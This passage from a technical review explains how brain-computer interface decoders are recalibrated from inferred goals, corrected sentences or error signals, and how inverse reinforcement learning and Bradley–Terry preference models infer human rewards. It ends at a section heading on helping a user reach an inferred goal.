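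Such corrections are absent when researchers test the method on old recordings. T5 was watching a cursor moved by another, working decoder, so he had no reason to correct the errors the outdated decoder would have made. Wilson and colleagues think this is why PRI-T did so much worse in those tests than under live control. PRI-T failed completely as the angle between the old and new decoder weights approached 90 degrees. At that angle, the old decoder's output has almost no relation to what the user intends, and live corrections would not help because the cursor would not respond to them. PRI-T therefore needs a decoder that still works to some extent.

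### Tests of PRI-T

The remedy is to update often. Wilson and colleagues simulated a user for 60 days with drift modeled on T5's, in which the cosine of the angle between the neural code on two days shrinks by 9% per day. The angle is about 24 degrees after one day, 75 after two weeks and almost 90 after 60 days. A method that starts from the first day's decoder on day 60 has nothing to work with, but a method that refits every day never has to bridge more than about 24 degrees. The simulated user took these times to reach a target on day 60:

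| Method | Starting from the first day's decoder | Refitting every day |
|---|---|---|
| No new weights, only a new gain | 9.57 s | – |
| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
| Calibration with known targets | – | 1.54 s |

With daily updates, neither RTI nor PRI-T differed significantly from calibration with known targets. PRI-T needed less data and worked better when neural signals were weak, which leaves RTI with few selections to learn from. However, the simulation favors both methods because the simulated user always aims at a target and the drift is steady.

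T5 then tested PRI-T for 28 days. The researchers calibrated the decoders with known targets on the first day only. T5 then alternated between a decoder that PRI-T updated after every block, a fixed decoder with corrected averages, and one that used factor analysis stabilization, an alignment method. He reached targets fastest with PRI-T throughout. With the fixed decoder, he needed an average of 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 on day 28, so his neural activity had apparently moved back toward its original pattern. Real drift is evidently less regular than in the simulation. The targets in this test appeared on the screen one at a time, and although the software did not use their positions, T5 was always trying to reach one.

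Everyday use is less orderly, and the evidence on inferring targets from it comes from recordings. T11 typed emails, browsed the web and read e-books with his BCI on three days. Wilson and colleagues trained decoders on these periods and tested them on separate tasks with known targets. With less than about 20 minutes of data, PRI-T generally produced better decoders than RTI. As the data increased, PRI-T's decoders came closer to one trained with known targets but still performed worse. Some of the remaining gap may come from moments when T11 wasn't aiming at anything, since the model has no state for "no target" and assigns a target to every time step. This work has not yet shown that T11 could keep control for weeks with labels inferred from everyday use.

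### Matching neural activity across days

Another group of methods aligns neural activity across days instead of inferring the user's aim. Factor analysis stabilization summarizes each day's firing rates with a few patterns shared by many channels, looks for the rotation that aligns the new day's patterns with those of a reference day, and passes the rotated activity to the old decoder. The adversarial domain adaptation network (ADAN) trains a neural network to align the activity without being limited to rotations. Both methods assume that, after the right transformation, the activity has the same distribution as before and the same activity still corresponds to the same intention.

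Over short gaps, this works about as well as inferring targets. The researchers compared methods on 239 pairs of T5's sessions, which they chose because corrected averages alone gave usable results. Factor analysis stabilization, ADAN and PRI-T all reached around 90% of the score of a decoder trained with known targets, compared with 78% for corrected averages. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and factor analysis stabilization raised the figure to 96%, so the two methods seem to make partly different errors.

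The symmetry of cursor control makes alignment less reliable over long gaps. If a user aims equally often in all directions, the activity patterns form a ring, which looks the same after any rotation, so its shape can't be used to tell which point means "right" and which means "up". Channels that have not changed can resolve this ambiguity, but fewer of them remain as time passes. Wilson and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the stabilizer's failures.

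Daily updates help alignment less than they help PRI-T. If each day's rotation is off by about 5 degrees in a random direction, the errors add up to about 39 degrees after 60 days. In Wilson and colleagues' simulation, the user took about twice as long per target with a stabilizer updated daily as with calibration on known targets, and on some days couldn't control the cursor at all. They also let the stabilizer's errors grow until the decoder was at least 70 degrees out of line with the neural code, then switched to PRI-T or RTI, both of which removed most of the error within five days. The stabilizer could at best avoid adding to the error because it compares each day only with earlier activity, whereas targets on the screen give PRI-T and RTI an outside reference that doesn't drift.

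### Sentences that a language model has corrected

When a user writes text, there is no on-screen target to infer, but a language model can correct many of the decoder's mistakes. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) used the corrected sentences as training labels in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Participant T5 attempted to write sentences by hand, and a neural network gave probabilities for each letter. One language model turned these into candidate sentences, and a larger one chose among them. The software then retrained the network with the CTC method described earlier, using the chosen sentence as the label for the new data and mixing in older data. Retraining took about nine seconds per sentence, compared with 36 seconds to write one.

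Over 403 days and 15 test sessions, the word error rate averaged 6.2% with this method and 26.5% with the original decoder. T5 was copying sentences, so the researchers knew the correct text and could compare retraining on pseudo-labels with retraining on the true sentences. In a reanalysis of the recordings, the error rate was 23.2% without retraining, 3.7% with pseudo-labels and 2.1% with the true sentences. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

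Most of the benefit depended on the language model. When the researchers retrained the network on its own uncorrected output, it got 19.2% of letters wrong, compared with 4.8% when they used sentences the language model had corrected. As with cursor decoders, training on the decoder's own output preserves its mistakes, while the language model adds information from outside the neural recording. Factor analysis stabilization, which had worked for cursors over short gaps, barely changed the word error rate for handwriting, which was 23.0% with it and 23.2% without.

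Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, introduced DietCORP, a lighter version for speech that stores no old data. For each sentence, it makes 64 copies of the neural recording, hides random stretches of each copy and adds noise. It then adjusts only the network's first layers, in a single step that takes 18 milliseconds. The researchers trained the decoder on 12 days of recordings from a woman with ALS and tested it on eight later days. Without adaptation, the word error rate ranged from 31% to 65%, and with DietCORP it stayed between 27% and 31%.

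### Unusual words

A language model's preference for common wording can also get into the labels. Feghhi and colleagues score each candidate sentence as

0.8 log P(sentence | neural activity) + log P(sentence)

where the first probability comes from the decoder and the second from the language model. Suppose that the user says "Ask Tia", and the decoder correctly finds "Tia" three times as likely as "tea". If the language model finds "tea" 100 times as likely, "tea" wins by about 41 to 1. The pseudo-label then contains the sounds T and EE but not the final vowel, so training teaches the network to ignore the activity that went with that vowel. If this lowers the decoder's preference for "Tia" from 3 to 1 to 2 to 1, "tea" will win by 57 to 1 the next time. Correct labels for other words with the same vowel push the other way, and the harm to common sounds is probably small. A name that is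 missing from the language model's vocabulary has no chance at all, because the label can never contain it.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly changing letters in the true sentences. The retrained network's error rate rose almost in proportion to the share of wrong letters, but more slowly after a language model corrected its output. The test probably understates the risk, since random errors partly cancel, whereas a language model's errors are all biased toward common phrases. T5 also copied his sentences from a standard collection of published English, which a language model predicts better than it would predict a person's nicknames and private jokes.

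If the decoder is bad enough, ordinary words go wrong too. In *ALIGN* (2026), Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues used DietCORP after a longer gap since the last labeled day. The standard network got 56% of words wrong in the first session and more than 90% from the second session onward. The language model still produces plausible sentences, but they have little to do with what the user said, and each round of training on them makes the decoder worse. This resembles the cursor example in which the wrong target had a probability of 98%, except that the user can't correct a sentence while it is forming, and in recordings can't react at all.

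Zhang and colleagues' remedy combines pseudo-labels with alignment. While one network learns to recognize speech sounds from labeled sessions, a second learns to tell from the first network's internal activity whether a recording comes from a labeled session or a later, unlabeled one. The first network is also trained to prevent the second from telling them apart, so it learns to rely on features that stay the same from day to day. Starting from this network, DietCORP kept the word error rate between 29% and 33% where the standard network had collapsed. ALIGN had an advantage in this comparison because it had also trained on unlabeled recordings from the days in between. It was less successful with T15's recordings and only five labeled sessions, getting 72% of words wrong 86 days after the last of those sessions, compared with 99% for the older network.

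It is safer to ask the user, as Card and colleagues did when they trained on sentences that T15 had confirmed. Fluency would have been a poor substitute for his judgment, because he rated the fluent sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. If they had trained on every decoded sentence uncorrected, nearly half of the labels would have contained a mistake. T15 changed about one word in eight in the sentences he corrected.

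If the decoder fails more often on unusual sentences and T15 didn't always correct the errors, the confirmed sentences contain too few of the words the decoder most needs to learn.

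## Learning when neither the goal nor the neural code is known

Every method for inferring targets or words during everyday use starts from a decoder that still works to some extent, which a new user doesn't have. If no cue specifies the goal either, the software has to infer both the user's goal and the meaning of their signals. Grizou (2019), in *The Open Vault Challenge*, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because inferring the goal requires a decoder, and training a decoder requires labels that depend on the goal.

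He built a vault to demonstrate a solution. To enter each digit of the code, the user looks at a screen where some digits are yellow and the others gray, then presses the yellow or gray button that matches their digit's color. After a few different colorings, only one digit fits all the answers. In the harder version, the buttons have no colors and the user decides privately which ones mean "yellow", but the vault still finds the digit.

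### A set of labels for each possible goal

The software lists every goal the user might have. For each one, it labels all the signals as if the user had that goal, and checks whether signals with the same label resemble each other. It then picks the goal with the most consistent labels. Those labels also show what the signals mean, so the software learns the goal and the user's code together.

Suppose a user watches a cursor move around a grid by itself and hopes it will reach a certain corner. Each move produces a signal in the user's brain, simplified here to one number, that depends on whether the user considers the move correct or wrong. The software doesn't know which numbers mean "correct".

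| Move | Signal | Label if the goal is top right | Label if the goal is bottom right | Label if the goal is bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | correct | correct | wrong |
| Up | 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Left | 8 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Down | 9 | wrong | correct | correct |
| Spread within labels | | 1 | 37 | 1 |

The last row shows the spread, which is the sum of the squared distances between each signal and the average for its label. If the goal is top right, the "correct" signals are 2 and 3 and the "wrong" ones are 8 and 9, so the spread is 4 × 0.5² = 1. If the goal is bottom right, the groups are 2 with 9 and 3 with 8, and the spread is 37. The top right corner is the better explanation because its spread is smaller, so low numbers mean "correct".

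However, the bottom left corner fits as well as the top right. Its labels are the opposite, so the groups are the same and only their names swap. More moves won't help, because every move toward one corner is a move away from the other.

The software can break the tie with an action that has the same label under both goals. If it reports that the cursor has reached the goal while the cursor is in the middle of the grid, the report is wrong whichever corner the user wants. A signal of 8.5 would then show that high numbers mean "wrong", so the goal would be the top right corner. Researchers can also assume something about the code in advance, such as that errors produce stronger signals.

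### Steering by judging the cursor's moves

Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) tried this with eight people in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. An error-related potential is the brain's response to noticing a mistake. *Error-related Potential Variability* (2023) describes it as typically having a negative peak 80–300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200–500 milliseconds.

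About every three seconds, a cursor on a grid of 25 squares either moved one square or indicated that it had arrived. Participants could see the goal and only had to judge each action. The software did not use the goal's position. For each possible goal, it labeled the signals accordingly and scored each one using a model fitted to all the others. Leaving out the scored signal matters because a model with many parameters can fit almost any labels in its training data. An earlier version had failed because it was overconfident, so this one used a distribution that gives a single odd signal less influence.

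To break ties, the researchers multiplied each goal's score by the ratio of the average power (squared size) of the "wrong" signals to that of the "correct" ones. In the example, this ratio is about 11 for the top right corner and 0.09 for the bottom left.

Participants needed an average of 165 actions for the first target, or about 16 minutes including breaks, and 60 for each later one. In 500 actions, the cursor reached an average of 6.9 correct targets and 1.5 wrong ones per person. More than 90% of the inferred labels were correct for every participant, even though a decoder trained on true labels classified only about 68% of single signals correctly. The inferred labels can be more accurate than the decoder because many unreliable signals together can identify the goal, which then determines the label of every action.

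In simulations on the same recordings, standard calibration took 202 actions, and the first target came after 306. It led to fewer correct targets than self-calibration did, at 4.0 per person, but almost no wrong ones (0.1). Self-calibration was faster but less reliable, and about 18% of its targets were wrong. Wrong targets also affect later attempts, because the software keeps the labels they imply. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the cursor confusing, since it sometimes moved to gather information instead of approaching the goal.

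The method assumes that the user has one of a limited number of goals, that they judge each move by whether it is the best one for that goal, and that they produce similar signals for similar judgments. The user must also keep the same goal until the cursor arrives. If they change their mind, the software may take much longer to settle on a goal or may learn from wrong labels.

### A face the participant has in mind

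The possible goals can't all be listed when the goal is a face, because faces vary continuously. In *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025) extended the idea with an algorithm called CURSOR. They used a neural network that turns 512 numbers into a picture of a face, so that the distance between two sets of numbers measures how different the faces are. Each of 29 participants looked at a target face, then watched a series of faces, one every half second, and silently counted those that showed the same person. The data consist of 9,234 EEG responses, each paired with the face that produced it.

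CURSOR takes a candidate face h and calculates its distance from every face zᵢ the participants saw:

dᵢ = ‖h − zᵢ‖

It then trains a regression to predict these distances from the EEG. If h is the target, this should work relatively well, because the brain's response depends on how similar a face is to the target. The size of the prediction error alone would be misleading. A candidate far from all the faces is at nearly the same distance from each, so its distances are easy to predict without any EEG. CURSOR therefore repeats the training with the EEG responses shuffled and computes

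S(h) = error with shuffled responses / error with real responses

The candidate with the highest score is its guess.

Among 60 candidates, the true target ranked between sixth and seventh on average, compared with about 30th by chance. The top-ranked candidate was at an average distance of 2.9 from the target, versus about 23 by chance. When CURSOR searched a simplified space of faces instead of choosing from a list, it came within 0.93 of the target. In a separate test, 53 people could not distinguish the target from a face 1.6 away. With shuffled EEG, the search ended 24 away from the target, so the information came from the brain responses.

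How the researchers prepared the data limits what this result shows. Participants had looked for 17 different faces, so to combine their data, the researchers kept each EEG response but replaced the face shown with a new one, as far from a common target as the original face was from the participant's own target. CURSOR had no access to the common target, but the researchers needed it to create the data. A participant's brain may also have responded to a face's hair or age, but in the new data only distance from the target can have a systematic effect, which builds in CURSOR's main assumption.

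The replacement may also have removed a tie between the target and the face farthest from it. The researchers originally generated each target's faces along a single path leading away from it. If such a path is straight and has length L, a face at distance d from the target is L − d from the far end. A regression can predict either distance equally well, so the face at the far end would score as well as the target.

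CURSOR also needs faces fairly close to the target. It could still get within a distance of 5 when the researchers removed all faces closer than 10, but not when they also removed faces farther away. In real use, it would have to find such faces without knowing the target. It would also need a lot of data from one person. Getting within 5 took about 2,000 responses, more than six times what the average participant contributed. Grizou and colleagues have not tested CURSOR in real time.

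### Known proportions instead of labels

EEG spellers show a grid of letters and highlight several at a time while the user concentrates on one. Highlights that include the user's letter, called targets, produce a different brain response from those that don't. The software doesn't know which highlights are targets, but the designer can control what proportion of them are. In *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017) used these known proportions to train a classifier without labels.

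Their speller alternated between two kinds of sequence. One had 8 highlights, of which 3 included the user's letter, whatever it was. The other had 18, of which 2 did. If μ₊ is the average response to a target, μ₋ the average response to a non-target, and μ₁ and μ₂ the averages for the two kinds of sequence, then

μ₁ = 3/8 μ₊ + 5/8 μ₋

μ₂ = 2/18 μ₊ + 16/18 μ₋

The software can measure μ₁ and μ₂ without labels and solve for the other two:

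μ₊ = 3.37 μ₁ − 2.37 μ₂

μ₋ = −0.42 μ₁ + 1.42 μ₂

For example, if the averages at one electrode are 4.375 and 2 microvolts, the target response is 10 microvolts and the non-target response is 1. The unequal proportions also prevent the tie from the grid example, because swapping "target" and "non-target" would contradict them.

These averages are enough to fit a linear classifier. With labels y of 1 for targets and −1 for non-targets, the squared error of a classifier with weights w is

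Σ (wᵀx − y)² = Σ [(wᵀx)² + 1] − 2wᵀ(N₊μ₊ − N₋μ₋)

where x is a response and N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of targets and non-targets. As in the cursor regression, only one part of the formula needs labels. Here it is the last term, which depends on them through the averages and the counts.

This calculation amplifies noise. If the two sequence averages are equally noisy, multiplying them by 3.37 and −2.37 makes the error in μ₊ about four times as large as the error in either average. More extreme proportions would reduce the noise, but they require more blank symbols that the user can never select. The researchers had already added ten blanks to the grid, partly to keep the brightness of the highlights equal.

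Thirteen people copied a 63-character sentence three times, and the classifier started from scratch each time. It got 84.5% of characters right, compared with 3% by chance. After the first seven characters, which took about three minutes, it got 90.2% right. When the researchers decoded each sentence again using the classifier as it was at the end of that sentence, 10 of the 13 participants had at most one error.

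Hübner and colleagues then used the same recordings to test expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the labels and refitting the classifier. It either worked extremely well from early on or barely improved for a long time, depending on its random starting point. Label proportions gave steadier results at the start, but by the end of the sentence expectation-maximization was usually better.

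The equations assume that targets produce the same average response in both kinds of sequence. The researchers found a significant difference in only one of 26 tests, and the participant in that test still spelled well. The equations also assume that the user concentrates on one letter. If the user's attention lapses equally often in both kinds of sequence, the estimated difference between targets and non-targets shrinks but keeps its direction, so the classifier needs more data but is not biased.

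Some newer spellers give every symbol its own flicker pattern, so each choice should produce a different sequence of brain responses. *Exploring new territory* (2024) tested two calibration-free methods on such a speller, with best accuracies between 89% and 97% on 31.5-second trials. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026) reports 72% accuracy on one-second trials, excluding one participant. Its data came from a study that had needed 672 seconds of calibration. The foundation models are large networks pretrained on other recordings, so part of their information about the neural code comes from outside the user's session.

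### Reactions and corrections

Software that can recognize an error-related potential can use the user's reaction to label a decoder's last action. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) review more than a decade of work and conclude that single error potentials can be detected. A system can respond by undoing the action or retraining its decoder.

However, the error detector usually needs its own calibration. *Framework for Electroencephalography-based Evaluation of User Experience* (2016) describes a typical procedure, lasting about 15 minutes, in which people use the arrow keys to move a rectangle toward a target and the software sends it the wrong way in 20% of moves. The labels are more certain than in cursor calibration because the errors are programmed, but they are still valid only if the user noticed the errors. The shape of the brain's response also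 varies with the task and with repetition, so a detector calibrated this way may not transfer to real use. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, note that how context affects detection is still poorly understood, especially when people do two things at once.

Approval is often a better label than an error signal. Suppose a decoder chooses correctly 90% of the time, and an error detector catches 80% of errors but raises a false alarm after 20% of correct choices. Of 100 choices, it flags 8 errors and 18 correct choices, so most alarms are false. Of the 74 choices it approves by raising no alarm, 72 are correct. An alarm is also less informative than approval, because with eight options it rules out only one.

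People who can press a button can correct mistakes themselves. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, trained typing interfaces on backspaces. If the user deletes a word, the software records that the choice was wrong, and otherwise that it was correct. A neural network learns to predict from the user's input x whether the user will keep a choice u, and the interface combines this with the probabilities from its existing decoder:

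P(u | x) ∝ P(user keeps u | x) × P_decoder(u | x)

For example, if the decoder gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 and "Tia" 0.3, but the network predicts that the user will keep them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.10 and 0.24, so the interface types "Tia".

Twelve people selected words by looking at them while a webcam recorded their eyes. Learning from their backspaces made the interface more accurate for ten of them. They deleted wrong words and kept correct ones in 98.6% of cases, but they were copying sentences and had no reason to accept a word that was merely close. In everyday use, leaving a word uncorrected is weaker evidence that the user intended it. T15 rated some of his sentences as only mostly correct, and a rule that treats every uncorrected word as intended would have mislabeled any errors he left in them.

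A pilot with one BCI user provides even weaker evidence. The interface chose the correct button out of four 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the older decoder. But the software generated the backspaces automatically from the known target, so the pilot did not test whether the user would have provided them. The new interface had also trained on more recent data, which could explain much of the improvement.

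### Commands that predict what happens

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, tried to do without corrections and without a list of goals. They assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. Their method tries out different interfaces and prefers those with a high mutual information between the user's command x and the resulting change from state s to state s′:

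I = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the user gives varied commands, and the second is low when the command can be inferred from the change. The score is one bit if a user gives two commands equally often and each always has its own effect, and zero if the interface responds at random.

The formula doesn't fully capture the assumption behind it. Reddy and colleagues derive it by adding the information the state gives about the command, H(x) − H(x | s), to the information the command gives about the next state, H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′). The H(x | s) term, which measures how erratic the commands are, cancels out, so in principle someone who gives random commands to a perfectly predictable interface could score as well as someone pursuing a goal.

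In practice, the score still predicted how well people did in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. Reddy and colleagues computed it for 540,000 time steps from earlier studies of typing, simulated robots and a video game in which players land a spacecraft. In one version of the game, the correlation was at first strongly negative, because an assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. It became positive when the researchers compared each command with the end of the game instead of the next moment. They chose this interval after seeing the true scores, which would not be available for a new user with an unknown goal.

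They then asked 12 people to steer a cursor with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. The software tried up to 30 angles, ten times each, and in under 30 minutes it usually found one that let people reach targets faster than random angles did. One likely reason is that confused users got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands have the same effect.

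The method tended to settle on either no rotation or a 180-degree rotation. Participants found a reversed mouse fairly easy to use, while angles near 90 degrees were hardest. This resembles the tie between opposite corners, except that here the user can adapt to the reversed interface. A high score therefore means that the user can operate the interface, but not that it follows the direction they would naturally move their hand.

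Reddy and colleagues have not tested the method on brain signals, and the number of weights in a decoder would be an obstacle. T5's linear cursor decoder had 384, while the rotated mouse had one unknown number and their largest interface had eight. The first author used that largest interface to play the landing game with hand gestures, and after 200 attempts he could usually avoid crashing but only occasionally landed.

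## Inferring rewards from human choices and actions

BCI researchers usually set the user's task, but in reward inference, researchers have to use a person's behavior to infer what they want. They choose a set of possible reward functions and a model of human behavior, observe what the person does, and compute which reward functions best explain it.

Suppose a taxi driver takes the highway instead of a shorter road through town. A reward function that counts only time explains this choice much better than one that counts only distance. Researchers can then use the time-based reward to predict the driver's route between two places with no recorded trips between them, which they could not do from a list of past routes alone.

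### Assuming that people choose perfectly

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the simplest human model, in which the person always takes the best available action. They worked out the set of all reward functions for which the observed behavior is optimal. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that such a reward function has to meet. For every state s and every action a,

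Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where a* is the action the person takes in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onward, with later rewards counting for less. In other words, the person's action must lead, on average, to a situation at least as good as any alternative would.

If someone buys tea every morning when coffee is also on sale, their choice is optimal as long as the reward for tea is at least as high as the reward for coffee. Rewards of 5 and 0 fit, as do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and 0. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest picking the reward function that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives by the largest margin. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, tea gets 1 and coffee gets −1. This gives a single answer, even though the person may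 care very little which drink they get.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) restricts possible rewards to weighted sums of known features. For driving, the features might be miles of highway and number of left turns. A learner whose trips have the same average features as an expert's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. It can therefore imitate the expert without finding out, for example, whether the expert dislikes left turns.

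The assumption that people always choose the option with the highest reward is fragile. If the tea drinker buys coffee on one morning in a hundred, the rewards have to satisfy both r(tea) ≥ r(coffee) and r(coffee) ≥ r(tea), so they must be equal, even though the drinker chose tea on the other 99 mornings.

### Choices with mistakes

The usual remedy is to use a noisy-choice rule as the human model. If r(a) is the reward of option a, the probability of choosing it is

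P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(a′))

where the sum covers all the options. This is the Boltzmann model, and β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. Psychologists and economists use the model too. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Among all the ways of choosing that come within a certain distance of the best reward on average, the Boltzmann model is the most random.

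If a person picks tea over coffee 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so

exp(β [r(tea) − r(coffee)]) = 4

and β times the difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. The data fix only this product. If β is 1, the difference is 1.39. If β is 5, the difference is 0.28, and if β is 0.1, it is 13.9. A careful person with a slight preference and a careless person with a strong one make the same choices.

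More choices by the same person can determine the relative sizes of the reward differences, if β stays the same. Suppose the person also picks tea over water 94% of the time, which is odds of 16 to 1. The product of β and the reward difference is then 2.77, so the difference between tea and water is twice the difference between tea and coffee. The model now predicts that the person will pick coffee over water 80% of the time. If they pick it only half the time, no set of rewards fits all three results, so something is wrong with the human model.

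Comparing preferences across people is harder, because someone who picks tea only 60% of the time may care less about tea or may pay less attention when ordering.

The assumed β also determines how quickly a researcher becomes confident. Suppose tea's reward is either 1 higher or 1 lower than coffee's, with equal prior probability, and a person buys tea three times and coffee once. The odds that tea is better are then 2.7 to 1 with β = 0.5, but about 400 to 1 with β = 3. Wilson and colleagues' model of cursor movement, P(θ) ∝ exp(κ cos θ), has the same form, with κ in place of β and the cosine of the angle between the movement and the target direction as the reward.

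### Choosing a whole route

A trip consists of many actions, and a noisy-choice model can apply to each action separately or to the trip as a whole. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the whole trip:

P(route) = exp(θᵀ f) / Z

Here f lists the route's features, θ their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights already include β, so it doesn't appear separately. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the observed trips, and the formula gives the one that favors particular routes no more than those averages require. To fit the weights, the software compares the observed averages with those the model predicts. If drivers make fewer left turns than predicted, for example, it lowers the weight of left turns. It keeps adjusting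 the weights until the averages match.

Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a first stretch of road before they split. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies noisy choice at each intersection gives 50% to the route that branches off at the start and 25% to each of the others, although the driver has no reason to prefer any of them.

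Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, including road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. For comparison, they tested a model in which drivers take the fastest route, and a maximum-margin model, with weights chosen to make the observed routes clearly better than the alternatives.

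| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each intersection | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model also made the drivers' real routes about 2.9 times as probable, on average, as the intersection model did. This is good evidence that the weights help predict routes, but weaker evidence that they describe what the drivers wanted, since a passenger may have chosen the route and the model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers. The researchers had also discarded about 30% of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or went in circles. Trips that go in circles would be the hardest to explain with a model of efficient driving.

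To give the weights a unit, the researchers scaled them so that a mile of interstate driving counts as the time it takes at 65 miles per hour, about 55 seconds. On this scale, each road segment adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds, which disfavors routes made of many short roads. Expressing the weights in seconds makes them easy to read but does not separate the drivers' preferences from their reliability.

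The same model can infer a destination from the first part of a trip. If a driver has gone from A to B, then

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Σ exp(θᵀ f from B) / Σ exp(θᵀ f from A)

where the sums cover all routes to that destination. Suppose a station and a hospital are both ten minutes from A. After four minutes of driving, the station is six minutes away and the hospital nine. The driver has lost no time if they are going to the station, but three minutes if they are going to the hospital. If there is one good route to each and every minute costs 1, the odds favor the station by e³, or about 20 to 1. The preference for saving time is now part of the human model, and the unknown is a goal, as it was for the cursor.

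### Training language models on preferences

Developers use the same model of choice to train language models on people's preferences. Raters read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model gives each answer a score, and the probability that a rater picks the first answer is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1. Training makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting scores differ by 1.39, as in the tea and coffee example.

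The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The size of the scores matters at this stage. If the penalty has weight λ, the best compromise between a high score and a low penalty is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its score, and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers were equally likely and their scores differ by 1.39, the higher-scoring one becomes 4 times as likely as the other when λ is 1, and 16 times as likely when λ is 0.5. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving λ. Direct preference optimization, an alternative method that still relies on Bradley–Terry, uses this relation to train the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

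Giving each answer one score amounts to assuming that all raters want the same thing. If half of them prefer a short answer by 4 to 1 and the other half prefer a long one by 4 to 1, each answer wins half the time, so both get the same score. The network learns that length doesn't matter, although every rater has a clear preference. Setting β to 1 for everyone also treats all raters as equally careful. If half the raters pick the better answer 90% of the time and the others click at random, the better answer wins 70% of the time, and the difference in scores falls from 2.20 to 0.85, as it would if careful raters had a weaker preference.

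The model also assumes that raters know enough to judge what they care about. Suppose they want accurate answers, but 80% of them pick an answer with an error they didn't notice. That answer gets the higher score. Adding more raters who miss the same error makes the score more precise but doesn't correct it.

### Corrections and other signals as choices

People also show what they want when they push a robot away, give it an instruction or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues treat each of these signals as a choice and model it with the Boltzmann formula. The researcher has to specify the options the person chose from and a "grounding", which maps each option to robot behavior that has a reward.

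| Signal | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors shown | That behavior |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | That behavior |
| Push | Every possible push | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Stopping at once, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behavior that fits the words |
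| State of a room | Every state it could have been in | The past actions that would lead to that state |

Suppose a robot is about to carry a full cup over a laptop and its owner switches it off. If the owner cares about the laptop, stopping has a reward 2 higher than carrying on. If they care only about getting the cup quickly, carrying on has a reward 2 higher than stopping. With β = 1, the owner would switch the robot off 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, so switching it off favors the first case by about 7 to 1. The robot can use this evidence to avoid laptops in the future, as well as stopping this time.

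How much a signal reveals depends on the options the person could choose from. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person chooses between two paths that both end at the goal, the choice gives evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives evidence about both, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else.

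Nobody can observe the options a person had in mind, so the researcher may assume the wrong ones. If the laptop's owner doesn't know where the off switch is, leaving the robot on isn't evidence of their preferences. The rewards may also leave out something that affected the choice. A user might leave a wrong word in a sentence to save the effort of fixing it, and the inference will then go wrong unless the reward includes that effort.

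The formula also needs a value of β for each kind of signal. A panicked press of the off switch and a leisurely comparison of two videos are unlikely to be equally reliable. If a robot uses the same β for both, it will give one of them too much weight.

### Helping a user reach an inferred goal

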